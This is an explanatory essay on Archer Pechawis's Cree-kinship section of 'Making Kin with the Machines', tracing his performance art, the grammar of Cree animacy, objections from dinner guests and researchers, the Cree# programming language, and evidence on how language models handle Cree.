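# Archer Pechawis on wahkohtawin: a Cree view of AI as possible kin in "Making Kin with the Machines"

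## What is "Making Kin with the Machines", and who is Archer Pechawis?

*Making Kin with the Machines* is an essay in which four Indigenous writers and artists ask whether people could treat artificial intelligence (AI) systems as relatives. Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite published it on 16 July 2018 in the *Journal of Design and Science*, a joint venture of the MIT Media Lab and the MIT Press. They draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought. Pechawis, a Plains Cree performance and new media artist, wrote the part on wahkohtawin, the Cree concept of kinship within and beyond the immediate family.

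The essay began as a competition entry. In November 2017 Joi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, published a manifesto called "Resisting Reduction". The following February Ito (2018) announced an open call for essays "in conversation with" it, so disagreement was welcome. Entrants had until 2 March to send a proposal of up to 300 words. Semi-finalists were to hear back on 2 April and then had until 1 June to write 3,000 to 5,000 words. The telephone conversation and the email that Pechawis cites in his section both date from May 2018, within that writing period. According to MIT ACT's *Gary Zhexi Zhang essayist and emerging artist* (2018), a notice about another winner, the journal received more than 260 proposals, invited 50 full essays and chose ten winners. Each winning essay earned $10,000, as MIT News reported in *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*. The MIT Press reprinted the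 piece as the opening chapter of *Against Reduction* (2021), by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, along with six of the other winners.

### What the authors accept in Ito, and what they reject

Ito was arguing against the Singularity, the idea that AI will grow exponentially until it supersedes human beings. In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, the version of the manifesto on his own website, he calls this idea a religion that suits people who have grown rich by solving problems with computers. He prefers the model of an ecosystem, in which the output of one process feeds the next and "everything interconnects". He repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that organisations can use people as cogs and levers. He also proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "extended intelligence", so that designers would think about a single system containing humans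 and machines. They would judge that system by its flourishing, which Ito takes to mean vigour and health rather than scale or power.

Lewis and colleagues accept the interconnection and say Indigenous people have been saying the same for millennia. (Ito mentions Indigenous people once in his manifesto, as people whose flourishing some conservationists support.) Lewis and colleagues reject the priority of human flourishing, which they call a "stubborn Enlightenment conceit". Their main evidence is a sentence in which Ito praises the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, for developing AI guidelines "around human well-being".

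This is a little hard on Ito. The four authors leave out the end of his sentence, "instead of around economic impact", which shows that he was contrasting people with money. He also ends by hoping that people can flourish in harmony with nature. But the objection holds even without its best quotation, because Ito describes machines as augmenting individual humans and, more importantly, the complex systems around them, and never asks what people might owe to a machine.

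The four authors propose a "circle of relationships" that would have room for network daemons (programs that run unseen in the background), robot dogs, weak AI and, eventually, strong AI. They want people to treat all of these respectfully and reciprocally, "and not as mere tools, or worse, slaves to their creators". They draw on the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr.'s two-part account of respect, in which people discipline themselves to act responsibly toward other forms of life and also seek communication and covenants with them on terms that suit both sides. The authors use the first part to explain why thinking about AI needs to become more diverse, and the second to begin planning what a relationship with AI would involve.

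Lewis later gave another reason for avoiding the word "tool". In a keynote with Kite that Garcia describes in *There Is No "Artificial" Intelligence*, he argued that people who see AI as a tool can stop thinking of it as a product of human effort, and so hand their responsibility over to the machine. This argument is about human accountability, so it would hold even if no machine ever deserved respect for its own sake. But accountability can also be a reason to call AI a tool, since, unlike a relative, a tool has an obvious owner.

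The essay opens with a joint introduction and a joint part on Indigenous epistemologies (ways of knowing). Three first-person sections follow, each starting with a line that identifies its author, which helps readers tell who holds which view. Arista, a historian of Hawaiʻi, writes about relations that are pono, or balanced. Pechawis writes about wahkohtawin. Kite, an Oglala Lakota artist and composer, writes about wakȟáŋ, that which cannot be understood. Lewis, a digital media artist at Concordia University in Montreal, has no section of his own. In the joint conclusion, all four say they do not know whether such distinctive frameworks can scale into general guidelines for relationships with AI.

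The jointly written pages include a disclaimer that there is no single Indigenous epistemology and that "none of us are speaking for our particular communities". Pechawis likewise writes that he speaks only for himself on AI and that he has leaned heavily on the knowledge and language keeper Keith Goulet. The contrast between relatives and tools or slaves also comes from the joint pages. Arista and Kite each use it, but Pechawis's section does not, so it would be a mistake to assume that his chief worry is people mistreating machines.

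### The wired drum

Pechawis came to the subject through performance. He was born in Alert Bay, British Columbia, in 1963 and was already making art in 1984, according to Vtape's artist page *Archer Pechawis*. He is of Cree and European ancestry, a member of Mistawasis First Nation in Saskatchewan, and now an associate professor at York University, according to the university's profile *Archer Pechawis*. On Storm Spirits' page *Archer Pechawis*, he describes himself as, among other things, a "First Nations Stand-Up Essayist" and "webmonkey".

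Pechawis grew up without the Cree language. He first encountered traditional teachings at fourteen, when his mother took him to a sweat lodge ceremony. As an adult, he studied Cree online two evenings a week with a teacher he calls a "lovely kohkom", or grandmother. He describes this in "Indigenism: Aboriginal World View as Global Protocol", his chapter in Loft and Swanson's *Coded Territories*, a 2014 collection on Indigenous new media art to which Lewis also contributed. He writes there that his understanding of the Cree world view is far from perfect, and he makes almost the same admission in the 2018 essay.

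The art came out of Vancouver in the 1990s. In the summer of 1990, a land dispute between Mohawk people and the town of Oka, Quebec, turned violent, and one person died. In *New Traditions*, Pechawis describes the burst of Aboriginal performance art that followed in Vancouver. He calls the performer a "cultural cryptographer", someone who encodes a work so that spectators take from it as much as their own cultural knowledge allows.

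In 1994 Pechawis had a vision of a performance that would reconcile the Cree and European halves of his inheritance. He planned to wire a traditional hand drum to a digital sampler, a device that plays back recorded sounds, and drop sound bites into powwow songs. He drew on punk and the audio collages of the hip hop group Public Enemy. Before building the drum, he took tobacco to two elders in his community, Bill Lightbown and Harriet Nahanee, and filmed their answers to his questions about technology and tradition. They taught him to regard technology as perfectly compatible with an Indigenous world view. Nahanee also told him, unprompted, that people are born with an ancestor's soul, and that when a great idea pops into your head you are receiving it from that ancestor. By her account, the electronic drum might not have been his own invention.

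The result was *Memory* (1997). Striking pads inside the drum set off the sampler, so while singing his own songs he could play samples of the two elders' voices, Jimi Hendrix, the Fugees, and cassettes of his late grandfather, Thomas John Pechawis, drumming and singing. Pechawis used the piece to ask his audience whether a round dance tune is still traditional if a heavy metal sample lands in the middle of it.

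At the time, despite what the elders had taught him, Pechawis himself did not think he had made "a real drum". He had not sought out the teachings on the ceremonial use of drums because he had not understood that his performance was a ceremony. Later he learned that a drum is a direct line to the spirit world, and that one sings the spirits in before cultural work and sings them out at the end. He means this literally. While he was building a second drum, one that could play video, Nahanee died. He waited for an appropriate time, asked her family for permission to keep using her voice and image, and performed *Memory_V2* with their blessing in 2010. He came to believe that by playing her footage he was calling her from the spirit world, and that he had turned a spiritual medium into a digital one.

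So by 2010 Pechawis already believed that a computer could take part in a ceremony. In both pieces, though, the machine connects people, some of them dead, and is not yet part of the relationship itself.

### *Horse*, and a warning about machines

Between the two drum pieces he wrote *Horse*, in which kinship with machines is a catastrophe. It began as a performance for the 2001 Longest Night Festival in Whitehorse, with a text called "Talking to My Horse, Whistling the Garry Owen". "Garry Owen" is an Irish drinking song that US cavalry officer George Armstrong Custer's military band played before and during battle.

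The history behind the work dates to 27 November 1868, when Custer's cavalry attacked the winter camp of the Cheyenne leader Black Kettle on the Washita River, in present-day Oklahoma. The camp had declared peace and was flying a United States flag. Hopkins's essay on the work, *Talking to my Horse, Whistling the Garry Owen*, puts the dead at between 60 and 150, with Black Kettle and his wife among the first.

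Pechawis tells the story differently. The narrator, who has recently married into Black Kettle's band, is out hunting in mid-November. He kills two antelope and fails to kill a third, which turns, looks at him and says, "Soon." When the soldiers come, the horses rebel. One after another, they throw their riders and attack the soldiers with teeth and hooves. Many horses die, and the camp escapes the massacre. The horses' leader then addresses his former master.

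The horse tells him that people will forget what the horses did that day. They will give up the horses for machines they make themselves, and in doing so will give up themselves. "You will come to believe that these machines are your relations," the horse warns. Hoping to become stronger, people will remake themselves in the machines' likeness and change their minds so that they and the machines can talk. On that day they will permanently lose their relation to the horses and to all the animal people. "Never will your machines show you loyalty, nor love," he says, and no machine will come to help in time of need as the horses have just done. The horse wants people to remember his words but expects that they won't.

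In this speech, the test of kinship is whether someone comes when you are in danger. The horses have just passed it at great sacrifice. By the horse's account, machines fail it and will keep failing it, however well they learn to talk.

Pechawis kept reworking the piece. FADO's *Talking to my Horse by Archer Pechawis* (2002) describes the April 2002 Toronto version, in which Afghan horses spoke to American soldiers, an idea prompted by a news photograph of troops on horseback in Afghanistan. Another starting point was a scene in Thomas Berger's book *Little Big Man*, where a horse warns its rider, in Cheyenne, that Custer is about to attack. A later version added a cello and a hand drum with a laptop inside that played video, so by then Pechawis was using a machine to deliver a prophecy against machines. He told Hopkins that the work was a gift, which is close to Nahanee's teaching about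 where ideas come from.

### Indigenism as the protocol

By 2014 he read *Horse* differently. In his chapter in Loft and Swanson, he takes it as an admonition to First Nations to keep their traditional world view while they adapt to new technology, so that they may have a solution to offer humanity. He writes that it does not warn against adopting technology as such. This reading fits the laptop in the drum better than it fits the horse's speech, which condemns the belief that machines are relations and denies outright that machines can love. The chapter quotes both lines without explaining them.

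Its central question is what would happen if people imagined, built and used modern technology "from an entirely Indigenist world view". Pechawis takes the term "Indigenism" from the writer Ward Churchill, for whom it means a synthesis of what land-based peoples around the world have learned over thousands of years. Pechawis uses it to mean embracing the whole of creation, including spirits, with deep humility about the place of humans in it. He wants a future in which "Indigenism is the protocol", which he contrasts with "grafting Aboriginal protocols onto existing methodologies".

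Pechawis uses the word "protocol" in two senses. In Indigenous settings, it means the right way to act toward others in a relationship or ceremony, such as taking tobacco to an elder before asking for knowledge, or singing the spirits in and out. In computing, it means a set of rules that machines follow to exchange data. He observes that the rules for ceremonial drums are as specific as those for internet traffic.

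The computing sense of "protocol" helps to explain what he wants. Machines cannot exchange anything without a shared protocol, so a network needs one before it can work. Grafting Indigenism onto existing technology would be more like the land acknowledgement at the start of a Canadian cultural event, which Garcia calls well-intentioned but often trite. The event then proceeds as it would have anyway. If Indigenism were the protocol, it would govern which technologies people set out to build, and on what terms.

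The chapter's only worked examples of such a technology are artworks. In its later, openly visionary pages, Pechawis suggests treating the six extra dimensions of superstring theory as possible realms of spirit, though this is not part of the physics. He also imagines self-sustaining technologies that an observer in orbit could not tell from nature, and people who give up their bodies to join a planetary network. The horse had warned against almost exactly that last step, but Pechawis does not remark on this.

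He does not call machines kin until 2018, when he writes that "these machines are our kin", the belief the horse had foretold as a delusion. His section of the essay does not mention *Horse*. The two positions may be compatible, because the horse is speaking to people who will abandon their animal relations in favour of machines. A circle of kin that included machines and kept the horses would avoid that part of the horse's criticism. The horse's other complaint, that a machine will never show loyalty or love, would still need an answer.

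## Why might a Cree view count AI as kin, and who disagrees?

The word wahkohtawin, which has several spellings, covers both being related and the rules that follow from it. Aseniwuche Winewak Nation's *ᐊᐧᐦᑯᐦᑐᐃᐧᐣ wahkôtowin*, a short guide based on interviews with elders and other members in 2018, uses the Cree writer Harold Cardinal's definition: "the principle and related laws that govern relationships and guide conduct". The guide also draws on Maria Campbell, for whom people owe respect to plants, animals, the land and spiritual beings as well as to each other, and on the scholar Shalene Jobin, who holds that all of creation has obligations to human beings in return. One interviewee, Tom McDonald, says the nation should protect the caribou's habitat because the nation's own well-being depends on it. Most interviewees, though, connected the word first with their own families and community,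 which one called "one big family".

Lindberg (2020), in *Nêhiyaw Âskiy Wiyasiwêwina*, a dissertation on Plains Cree law, treats wahkohtawin as the overarching principle that governs relations. Its aim is good living, which Lindberg thinks humans share with non-human beings. Plains Cree law has separate words for wrongs against each: pâstâhowin is a transgression against humans, while ohcinêwin is a transgression against "non-human beings and things". Another pair covers wrongs committed in speech, so a person can wrong an animal by talking about it badly. Lindberg presents this as one theory of Plains Cree law among others. If it is right, a person can have legal duties toward something that is not a person, and perhaps toward something that is not alive.

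### What a kin term commits people to

A Cree kin term shows whose relative someone is. Chelsea Vowel, a Métis writer who explains the terms on the blog apihtawikosisan, gives the examples nikâwiy, "my mother", and kikâwiy, "your mother". "Kookum" means "your grandmother", so English speakers who say "my kookum" are saying "my your grandmother".

The terms also divide the work of raising a child. A mother's sister is nikâwîs, "my little mother", and a father's brother is nohcâwîs, "my little father". Makokis, Kopp and colleagues (2020), in *Cree Relationship Mapping*, call such terms "job descriptions". Leona Makokis is an elder, and the team wrote mainly for social workers, whose standard family diagrams follow bloodlines. A little mother shares a mother's responsibilities, and anyone who does that work is a little mother, even if she is not a blood relative. Cree has no words for step-relatives.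 The father's sister, nisikos, and the mother's brother, nisis, handle discipline so that it does not damage the child's relationship with the little mothers and little fathers.

Kinship can involve keeping a distance. Vowel describes an older practice in which a person and their spouse's parent of the opposite sex did not speak directly to each other, out of respect.

Calling someone a relative in Cree implies a good deal about how the two of you should treat each other, but it doesn't necessarily mean that you are close or that you fully trust them.

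### Animate socks and inanimate shoes

Pechawis approaches AI through grammar. In his section of the essay by Lewis and colleagues, he explains that nēhiyawēwin, the Plains Cree language, divides everything into animate and inanimate, and that neither is better than the other. A record player is animate, but a record, a radio and a television set are inanimate. Certain toys are animate only while a child is playing with them.

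"Animate" and "inanimate" are names for two classes of Cree noun, much as "masculine" and "feminine" are in French, so the fact that "record player" is animate doesn't mean Cree speakers believe record players are alive. *Gender*, a page of an online Plains Cree grammar, makes the comparison with French and notes that the word for "sun" is masculine in French but feminine in German. In Cree, socks (asikanak) are animate and shoes (maskisina) are inanimate. Living things are mostly animate, but no single criterion defines the whole class. *Gender* suggests that animate nouns are "marked as special", often through some connection with life. People, animals and trees have life, reproductive organs help create it, and winter clothing helps people survive the cold, which would explain why socks are animate. Pipes, stones and feathers contribute to spiritual life. The record player may be animate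 because it turns.

In 1976 the linguists Regna Darnell and Anthony Vanek, working from Cree dictionary entries, proposed that the things named by animate nouns all have power. Dahlstrom tests this idea on Fox, a related language, in *Motivation vs. Predictability in Algonquian Gender*. The Fox nouns for medicine, sage and the sacred bundle are all inanimate, even though the bundle is an extremely important and holy object. Dahlstrom concludes that power explains why many nouns are animate but does not define the class.

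According to Dahlstrom, the animate class centres on people, animals and spirits, and other nouns join it through particular associations. A doll is animate because it represents a human being. These links make sense once learned, but nobody could have predicted them, and a few nouns seem to have none. The Fox word for an automobile is animate, presumably because automobiles move, yet the words for a tractor and a jet are inanimate. In Cree, likewise, the word for a car is animate and the word for an aeroplane is not.

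Speakers can also move some nouns from one class to the other. In one Fox text, a man prays to a stone heated for a sweat lodge, and the normally inanimate noun for the stone becomes animate. The noun for a strawberry can also become animate when someone addresses the strawberry. The noun for the sacred bundle cannot, and in another story a character speaks to a house whose noun stays inanimate. Plains Cree has a few recorded cases of inanimate nouns becoming animate, while movement the other way is rare. Pechawis's toys fit this pattern. A Cree speaker who talked regularly with an AI system might come to use an animate noun for it, but the tractor and the jet show that such guesses can be wrong.

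### The argument, and what it lets in

For Pechawis's purposes, it does not matter which class AI would fall into. Once he has explained the two classes, he says that animate or inanimate, "all things have a place in our circle of kinship". His argument can be set out in three lines:

1. All things, animate or inanimate, have a place in the circle of kinship.
2. AI systems are among those things.
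3. So AI systems have a place in the circle of kinship.

This would work equally well if every noun in Cree were inanimate. It has to, because the Cree word for land is an inanimate noun, as are the words for lake and river, and yet land is a relation in all the Cree accounts above. (Makokis and colleagues do call the land animate, but they are describing its part in nurturing a child, not the noun's grammatical class.) If only animate nouns could name relatives, the land could not be one. The record player probably helps Pechawis in a different way, by getting readers used to the idea that a Cree speaker might put a manufactured device in the same class as a bear.

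I think the first line is the weakest point in the argument. Pechawis states it without arguing for it, although it is close to what the Aseniwuche Winewak guide and Lindberg say, so he did not make it up to suit machines. The guide's phrase is "all of creation", but its examples are plants, animals, land and spiritual beings. Someone could accept all of those as relatives and still deny that a company's software belongs to creation in the relevant sense. Lindberg's word "things" could more easily include software, but a law against wronging things need not make every thing a relative. Pechawis does not discuss these objections.

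If the first line is true, the circle includes toasters, parking tickets and the military AI that Pechawis imagines running autonomous killing machines. The argument doesn't require consciousness either. It already makes a pocket calculator kin, although Pechawis says he is assuming strong AI, meaning machines capable of consciousness.

The conclusion that AI is kin is not trivial, because on this view someone who knows that a thing is a relative has to work out how to treat it. Pechawis glosses nēhiyaw nisitohtamowin, Cree understanding, as "doing something with what you know", and Makokis and colleagues similarly write that "to know is to do". The right treatment will be different for a sister, a caribou and a toaster. The remaining questions are what kind of relative an AI would be and what each side would owe the other.

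What people would owe AI is easier to work out than what AI would owe people. Lindberg finds in the story of the gifting of horses an account of what people owe to those they burden, which could easily be extended to machines that people put to work. If creation has obligations to human beings, as Jobin holds, AI should have some too, but Pechawis does not say what they are. The warning in *Horse* about loyalty and love would also apply to these obligations. Makokis and colleagues define a little mother as an "animate being" who shares a mother's responsibilities, so an AI might have a place in the circle and still not qualify for any of the closer roles.

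### The dinner party and the baby giraffe

In early 2018 Pechawis and his wife gave a dinner party for a group of mostly Native friends, and he raised the idea of accepting AIs into the circle of kinship. He was surprised that most of the guests were against it, and more surprised by how vehement some of them were. He does not record how many people were there or what they said. They came from several nations, so their reaction is not evidence of what Cree people in particular think. It does suggest that people familiar with Indigenous ideas of kinship can still find including AI far from obvious.

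The guests' refusal is also a little puzzling on Pechawis's own terms. If all things already have a place in the circle, his friends had nothing to accept or refuse. He seems to treat kinship both as a fact about the world, which people can only recognise or ignore, and as a community's choice to take someone in. The three-line argument supports only kinship as a fact, while his friends may well have been answering a question about the choice.

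The language keeper Keith Goulet reacted differently when he and Pechawis spoke by telephone that May. When Pechawis asked whether "we" would accept AIs into the circle, Goulet immediately discussed how people would address them. An AI that was a younger person would be nisîmis, "my younger brother or sister", and one that was an older sister would be nimis. There would also be forms for uncles and aunts.

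With this answer, Goulet gave the AI a position in a family, and that position also determines how it is related to the other members. If a woman calls an AI nimis, it is her children's nikâwîs, or little mother, and shares in bringing them up. If a man calls it nimis, it is his children's nisikos, and one of its jobs is to discipline them. Goulet does not spell this out in the remarks that Pechawis reports, but it follows from the kin terms as Vowel and Makokis and colleagues explain them. It may also help explain the vehemence at dinner, since few parents would want a machine to discipline their children because of something the parents had agreed to in conversation.

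Pechawis then asked whether Goulet would accept an AI into his own circle of kin. Goulet thought about it and said "yes, but with a proviso". As an example, he said that he, like most people, would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He also thought that many Cree people would flatly refuse to accept AIs, and Pechawis agrees this is likely.

Pechawis infers that acceptance depends on several factors, among them how human a being seems, or perhaps how natural. Humanness fits the example better, since a giraffe is as natural as a grandchild. On a simpler reading, Goulet's proviso is about how to treat an AI relative rather than whether to accept one as kin. A baby giraffe and a baby grandchild both need care, but nobody raises them in the same way, and it would be wrong to neglect the grandchild for the giraffe. Pechawis reports the example in a single sentence, so it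 is hard to be sure, but this reading fits the way the kin terms work.

### "Exploitative, capitalist technology"

In a follow-up email on 22 May 2018, one of the dinner guests was "cautious about making AI kin", because people had already advanced AI as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". The guest thought that things did not bode well if AI took that route. This is milder than a refusal, since a different route might have a different outcome. The guest objects to how people make and use AI, and does not say that a machine cannot be a relative.

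Pechawis calls his guests' concerns valid. He says they point to real problems in how people produce and deploy weak AI, and adds that strong AI has a "staggering potential for abuse". He still believes that nēhiyaw nisitohtamowin "tells us these machines are our kin", and he closes by asking people to imagine those relationships "based not on fear but on love".

This only partly answers the email. If kinship is a fact, a relative who was badly brought up is still a relative, so Pechawis can accept everything the guest says about capitalism and keep his conclusion. But the guest was talking about *making* AI kin, which is also the phrase in the essay's title. People choose to make kin, so it is reasonable to ask who benefits. When a person calls a company's product a sister, the company may receive some of the trust a sister would get, without earning it. Pechawis doesn't address this worry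 in the passage about love or in the argument from "all things".

However, if wahkohtawin means that relatives should love one another, that love can include discipline and distance. The nisikos who disciplines a child is also a cherished relative, and the son-in-law who did not speak to his wife's mother was showing her respect. In this sense, a person could love an AI relative while restricting what it may do and not confiding in it. That would address much of the guest's concern, although Pechawis does not make the point himself.

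### Can an AI carry an obligation?

A more direct challenge comes from Australia. Carlson and Worrell (2026), in *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility*, describe an Indigenous-led project in which they asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about AI. According to their report, *Relational Futures*, 36 people answered a survey and 22 took part in yarning circles, a form of group conversation. The researchers showed participants a picture of an "AI Elder", an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear, and asked whether it could be useful, for example to people reconnecting with their culture. They also invited participants to imagine an AI built around care, cultural knowledge and responsibility to community rather than speed and efficiency.

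The participants asked bluntly who the AI Elder would speak for, who it would answer to, and how it could have any real relationship with a community. Carlson and Worrell agree with them. Elders are part of a community, and people trust them because of their relationships, responsibilities and accountability over time. The two researchers write that an AI "can't be held accountable, can't carry obligation". *Relational futures* recommends clear limits on the use of AI in care and relational contexts, so that human accountability stays central.

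Carlson and Worrell's objection that AI cannot carry obligations is better than the one in the email, because it would still apply if a kinder company, or a Cree one, had built the machine. Obligations run both ways in wahkohtawin, and Pechawis does not say what the AI would owe. Carlson and Worrell do not argue their point at length, but someone who thinks AI can carry obligations should be able to say what happens when an AI aunt neglects a child. At present, the people who built or deployed the AI would be held responsible.

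Still, the objection does not refute the three-line argument. A caribou cannot be held to account either, yet it is a relation. Carlson and Worrell were not writing about Cree kinship, and an Elder has authority, which is much more than a place in the circle. Their participants could consistently refuse an AI Elder and accept an AI as a humbler relation, though the study gives no sign that they wanted to. Goulet's first term was nisîmis, a younger sibling, and families do not usually ask their youngest member for advice on cultural matters.

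## What does Pechawis fear from AI, and what does the section propose?

Pechawis sets his section of the essay by Lewis and colleagues partly in a "speculative future". He assumes two ideas from science fiction, that strong AI exists and that conscious machines can mix with people through avatars.

Pechawis objects to the assumption that AIs would all be alike. A military AI that operates killing machines would be profoundly different from one that oversees the United States' electrical grid. He also expects AIs to differ according to their developers' programming languages, coding style and, perhaps more importantly, cultural values and assumptions. He writes that people rarely discuss those values, but that for him as an Indigenous person they are "the salient question".

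### Machines that do as they are told

Pechawis worries about "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations". He says he is not worried about machines "going Skynet", or turning on humanity like the military computer in the *Terminator* films. The hyper-intelligences he fears would carry out social, economic and military strategies based on the values that, in his view, have fostered genocide against Indigenous people and brought everyone to the brink of environmental collapse. They would repeat their creators' mistakes, with greater consequences and "even less public accountability".

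Much AI safety research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Pechawis's fear would remain even if that research fully succeeded. If a government planned to drive people off their land and an AI carried out the plan exactly, the AI's obedience would be the problem. The AI wouldn't need to be conscious to do this, so the fear doesn't depend on the speculative premise.

Bad values could reach such a system through the developers who build it, or through an institution that puts a well-built system to a bad use. Pechawis's list of influences is mostly about the first. Lewis stresses the second in a 2022 podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI*. He argues that a system can work properly mathematically and still have horribly biased consequences. In his example, British camera surveillance, he locates the bias in the decision that it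 is acceptable to watch a whole town, and not necessarily in the cameras or their software. If Lewis is right, changing who builds AI would deal with only part of the threat. Both of Pechawis's proposals are about who makes the machine and what it learns, so neither would directly restrain the governments and corporations that use it.

### Programming in Cree

The first proposal is that Indigenous people develop AI themselves. A key part would be programming languages grounded in nēhiyaw nisitohtamowin, or in the cultural framework of whichever people does the work. Programmers write code in an "integrated development environment", or IDE. Pechawis wants an "indigenized development environment", in which Indigenous values would be fundamental to every programming choice.

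Jon Corbett, a Nehiyaw-Métis media artist, has built something close to this. In 2014 Corbett tried to write code with Cree words in syllabics, the script many Cree speakers use, and the software displayed the characters as empty boxes. *ᐊᒐᐦᑭᐯᐦᐃᑲᓇ ᒫᒥᑐᓀᔨᐦᐃᒋᑲᓂᐦᑳᓂᕽ* (Corbett, 2023) describes the project that followed, a programming language with two forms. Cree# (pronounced "Cree-sharp") uses the Latin alphabet, and âcimow uses syllabics. The programmer inserts code into a transcribed story, and running the code produces moving images of the story.

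Translating English programming terms into Cree did not work. When Corbett asked an Elder for the Cree word for "computer", the Elder replied that there really wasn't one, though some people use a phrase that means roughly "making marks in a box of shadows without a pen". So Corbett turned to metaphor. Cree# uses sîpiy, "river", where an English-based language uses "if". Each possible course of action is a sîpîsis, or creek, which can end or rejoin the river. In one sample program, the computer checks what is in a berry bag. If it finds blueberries, it adds a raspberry and stops. The river metaphor came from Kari Noe, a Hawaiian game developer whose team had used the Hawaiian word for "river" in the same way.

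Other features come from Cree grammar and ceremony. The ending *-osis* means "small", and adding it to a variable called atim ("dog") lowers the variable's value by one. The Esolang wiki page *Cree#* also lists a command for smudging (the ceremonial burning of plants) and markers that identify or protect parts of a story. Corbett suggests thinking of the ones and zeros of computer code as animate and inanimate, and has come to see computers as "animate creatures".

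The work is still largely one person's research. Corbett told SFU in an interview (2023) that the Cree toolkit "would/will include" a Windows version of the language, a dictionary and a keyboard. Corbett's doctoral dissertation at the University of British Columbia, *ᓀᐦᐃᔭᐤ ᒫᒥᑐᓀᔨᐦᒋᑲᓂᐦᑳᐣ ᐃᑖᑎᓯᐏᐣ* (2025), combines the software and the keyboard designs in a general framework for Indigenous computing.

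Writing an AI in Cree# would probably not be enough to give it Cree values. The behaviour of a modern language model depends mostly on the text it learns from and the answers its developers reward. If a company rewrote its training code in Cree# and changed nothing else, it would get much the same model. The programming language now looks like one of the weakest influences Pechawis lists.

In one example, Corbett wrote a program that drew family portraits out of digital beads, placing each row from left to right. This was efficient, but it broke the thread, and a continuous thread has a special meaning in Métis beadwork. So Corbett rewrote the program to run left to right and then right to left, as a hand would. The new version reflected Métis values without a Cree programming language, because Corbett knew why the thread mattered. This was one of the experiences that later led to the Cree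 programming project.

Cree# most clearly benefits Cree programmers, who can give a computer instructions without switching into English. This benefit is worthwhile even if Cree# has no effect on hyper-intelligences.

Indigenous people are also developing AI in other ways. The company wasikan kisewatisiwin, Cree for "kind electricity", has an AI tool that detects inaccurate representations of Indigenous people in written content (Calgary Journal, 2026). *An Indigenous AI framework* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Indigenous technologists at a July 2026 gathering in Montreal presented smaller, open-source models that use less energy and serve their communities' economic interests.

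Pechawis recognizes that his first proposal can have only a limited effect. By his figures, Indigenous people make up 5% of the population in Canada and 2% in the United States, so even in the best case they would produce "only a tiny fraction" of the world's AI. This matters less if the aim is to serve a particular community, and Lewis defines good technology as technology that responds to local conditions. But Pechawis offered the proposal to mitigate a threat from everyone else's AI, so he asks what else people can do.

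### Inviting the machines in

His second proposal is to befriend AIs that other people have built. Some self-aware AIs might be curious about the world and the humans in it. Indigenous people could offer them "an entrée into our cultures", starting with language. Pechawis expects that an advanced AI would find learning an Indigenous language "a trivial matter". Once the AI was fluent in Cree, sharing nēhiyaw nisitohtamowin with it and welcoming it into cultural processes would be much simpler. Depending on the AI, some hosts might even invite it to sacred ceremonies.

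*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) conflates the two proposals in its summary of the section, presenting a Cree programming language as the means of bringing an AI into the community. In the essay, the means is the Cree language itself, and the AI could come from anywhere.

The idea of inviting an AI to a ceremony leads Pechawis to several questions that he leaves open. Does an AI automatically attain a spirit when it becomes self-aware? Or do AIs that are not yet conscious already have spirits, as he believes many objects do? Would AIs have a spirit world of their own, or would they share the human one and add new spirit-beings to it? And could people grasp an AI's spirituality at all? (Kite, who doubts that humans can create spirits, takes up a similar question in the Lakota section.)

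These questions are partly practical for someone who sings the spirits in before a performance. The second also affects the proposal's timing. If present-day AIs already have spirits, their hosts may have duties toward them now, and waiting for them to become conscious would be a mistake.

The proposal has a serious gap, which Pechawis partly acknowledges. He writes that many self-aware AIs "would not be in contact with the general populace", and these would presumably include the military AI and the anonymous strategists he fears most. The AIs with the time and freedom to visit may have been the least dangerous to begin with.

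One possible reply is that AIs may turn out to be less varied than Pechawis expected, since companies now sell the same model to the public and to governments. If a model's developers taught it Cree values during training, those values might still affect its behavior when a government uses it. But a friendly conversation with one copy generally doesn't change the others. The developers would have to agree to teach the model these values, and the customer could still instruct it to do something else.

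Pechawis also relies on fluency to bring an AI closer to Cree values. He says only that it would make sharing them simpler, which is plausible, but a fluent speaker can still be hostile to those values. Nineteenth-century missionaries learned Cree to replace the beliefs of the people who spoke it. Pechawis himself held many of these values before he studied the language as an adult. An AI could also speak perfect Cree and still lack nēhiyaw nisitohtamowin, which involves acting on what you know.

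Teachers of human learners face the same difficulty. Feakins (2026), in the Canadian business publication *The Logic*, quotes Sara Child, a Kwakiutl educator, on the goal of developing speakers who "carry the soul of the language". Child believes decades of revitalisation work have not yet achieved this.

### How trivial is it to learn Cree?

Nobody appears to have published a scored test of how well the language models of 2025 and 2026 handle Plains Cree. The most direct evidence is older and informal. In October 2024, Antti Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, was investigating a series of fraudulent language books sold on Amazon. In *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, Arppe (2024) checked the first eight verbs in the Plains Cree material and found five entirely wrong. The book also translated the noun amisk, "beaver", as "time".

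Arppe suspected that someone had produced the books with a chatbot, so he gave similar requests to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on a small model, GPT-4o mini. It answered readily, but mostly with nonsense. It correctly translated mīcisow as "to eat" in a list of verbs, then listed the same word as an adjective meaning "good". In one list pākwāhk meant "to run", and in the next it meant "to play". The second list had a new word for "to run", wāhkōhtow, which is almost identical to the first part of wahkohtawin, "being related".

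Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best recent evidence comes from tests on other languages with little online text:

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *BYOL* (2026) | Multiple-choice questions, asked in English and in Inuktitut, an Inuit language | Accuracy fell by over 50% in Inuktitut; translating the questions into English first raised GPT-5's accuracy by 11.5% |
| *M-GATE* (2026) | Translation of difficult text into another language and back | Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.72 over 29 languages, but scored 0.45 for Quechua and 0.37 for Guarani; GPT-5.2 averaged 0.71 and scored 0.30 for both |

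Quechua and Guarani each have millions of speakers, far more than Plains Cree, so a model that does poorly in them would probably do poorly in Cree too. But stronger models have come out since both tests, and Cree is not closely related to any of these languages.

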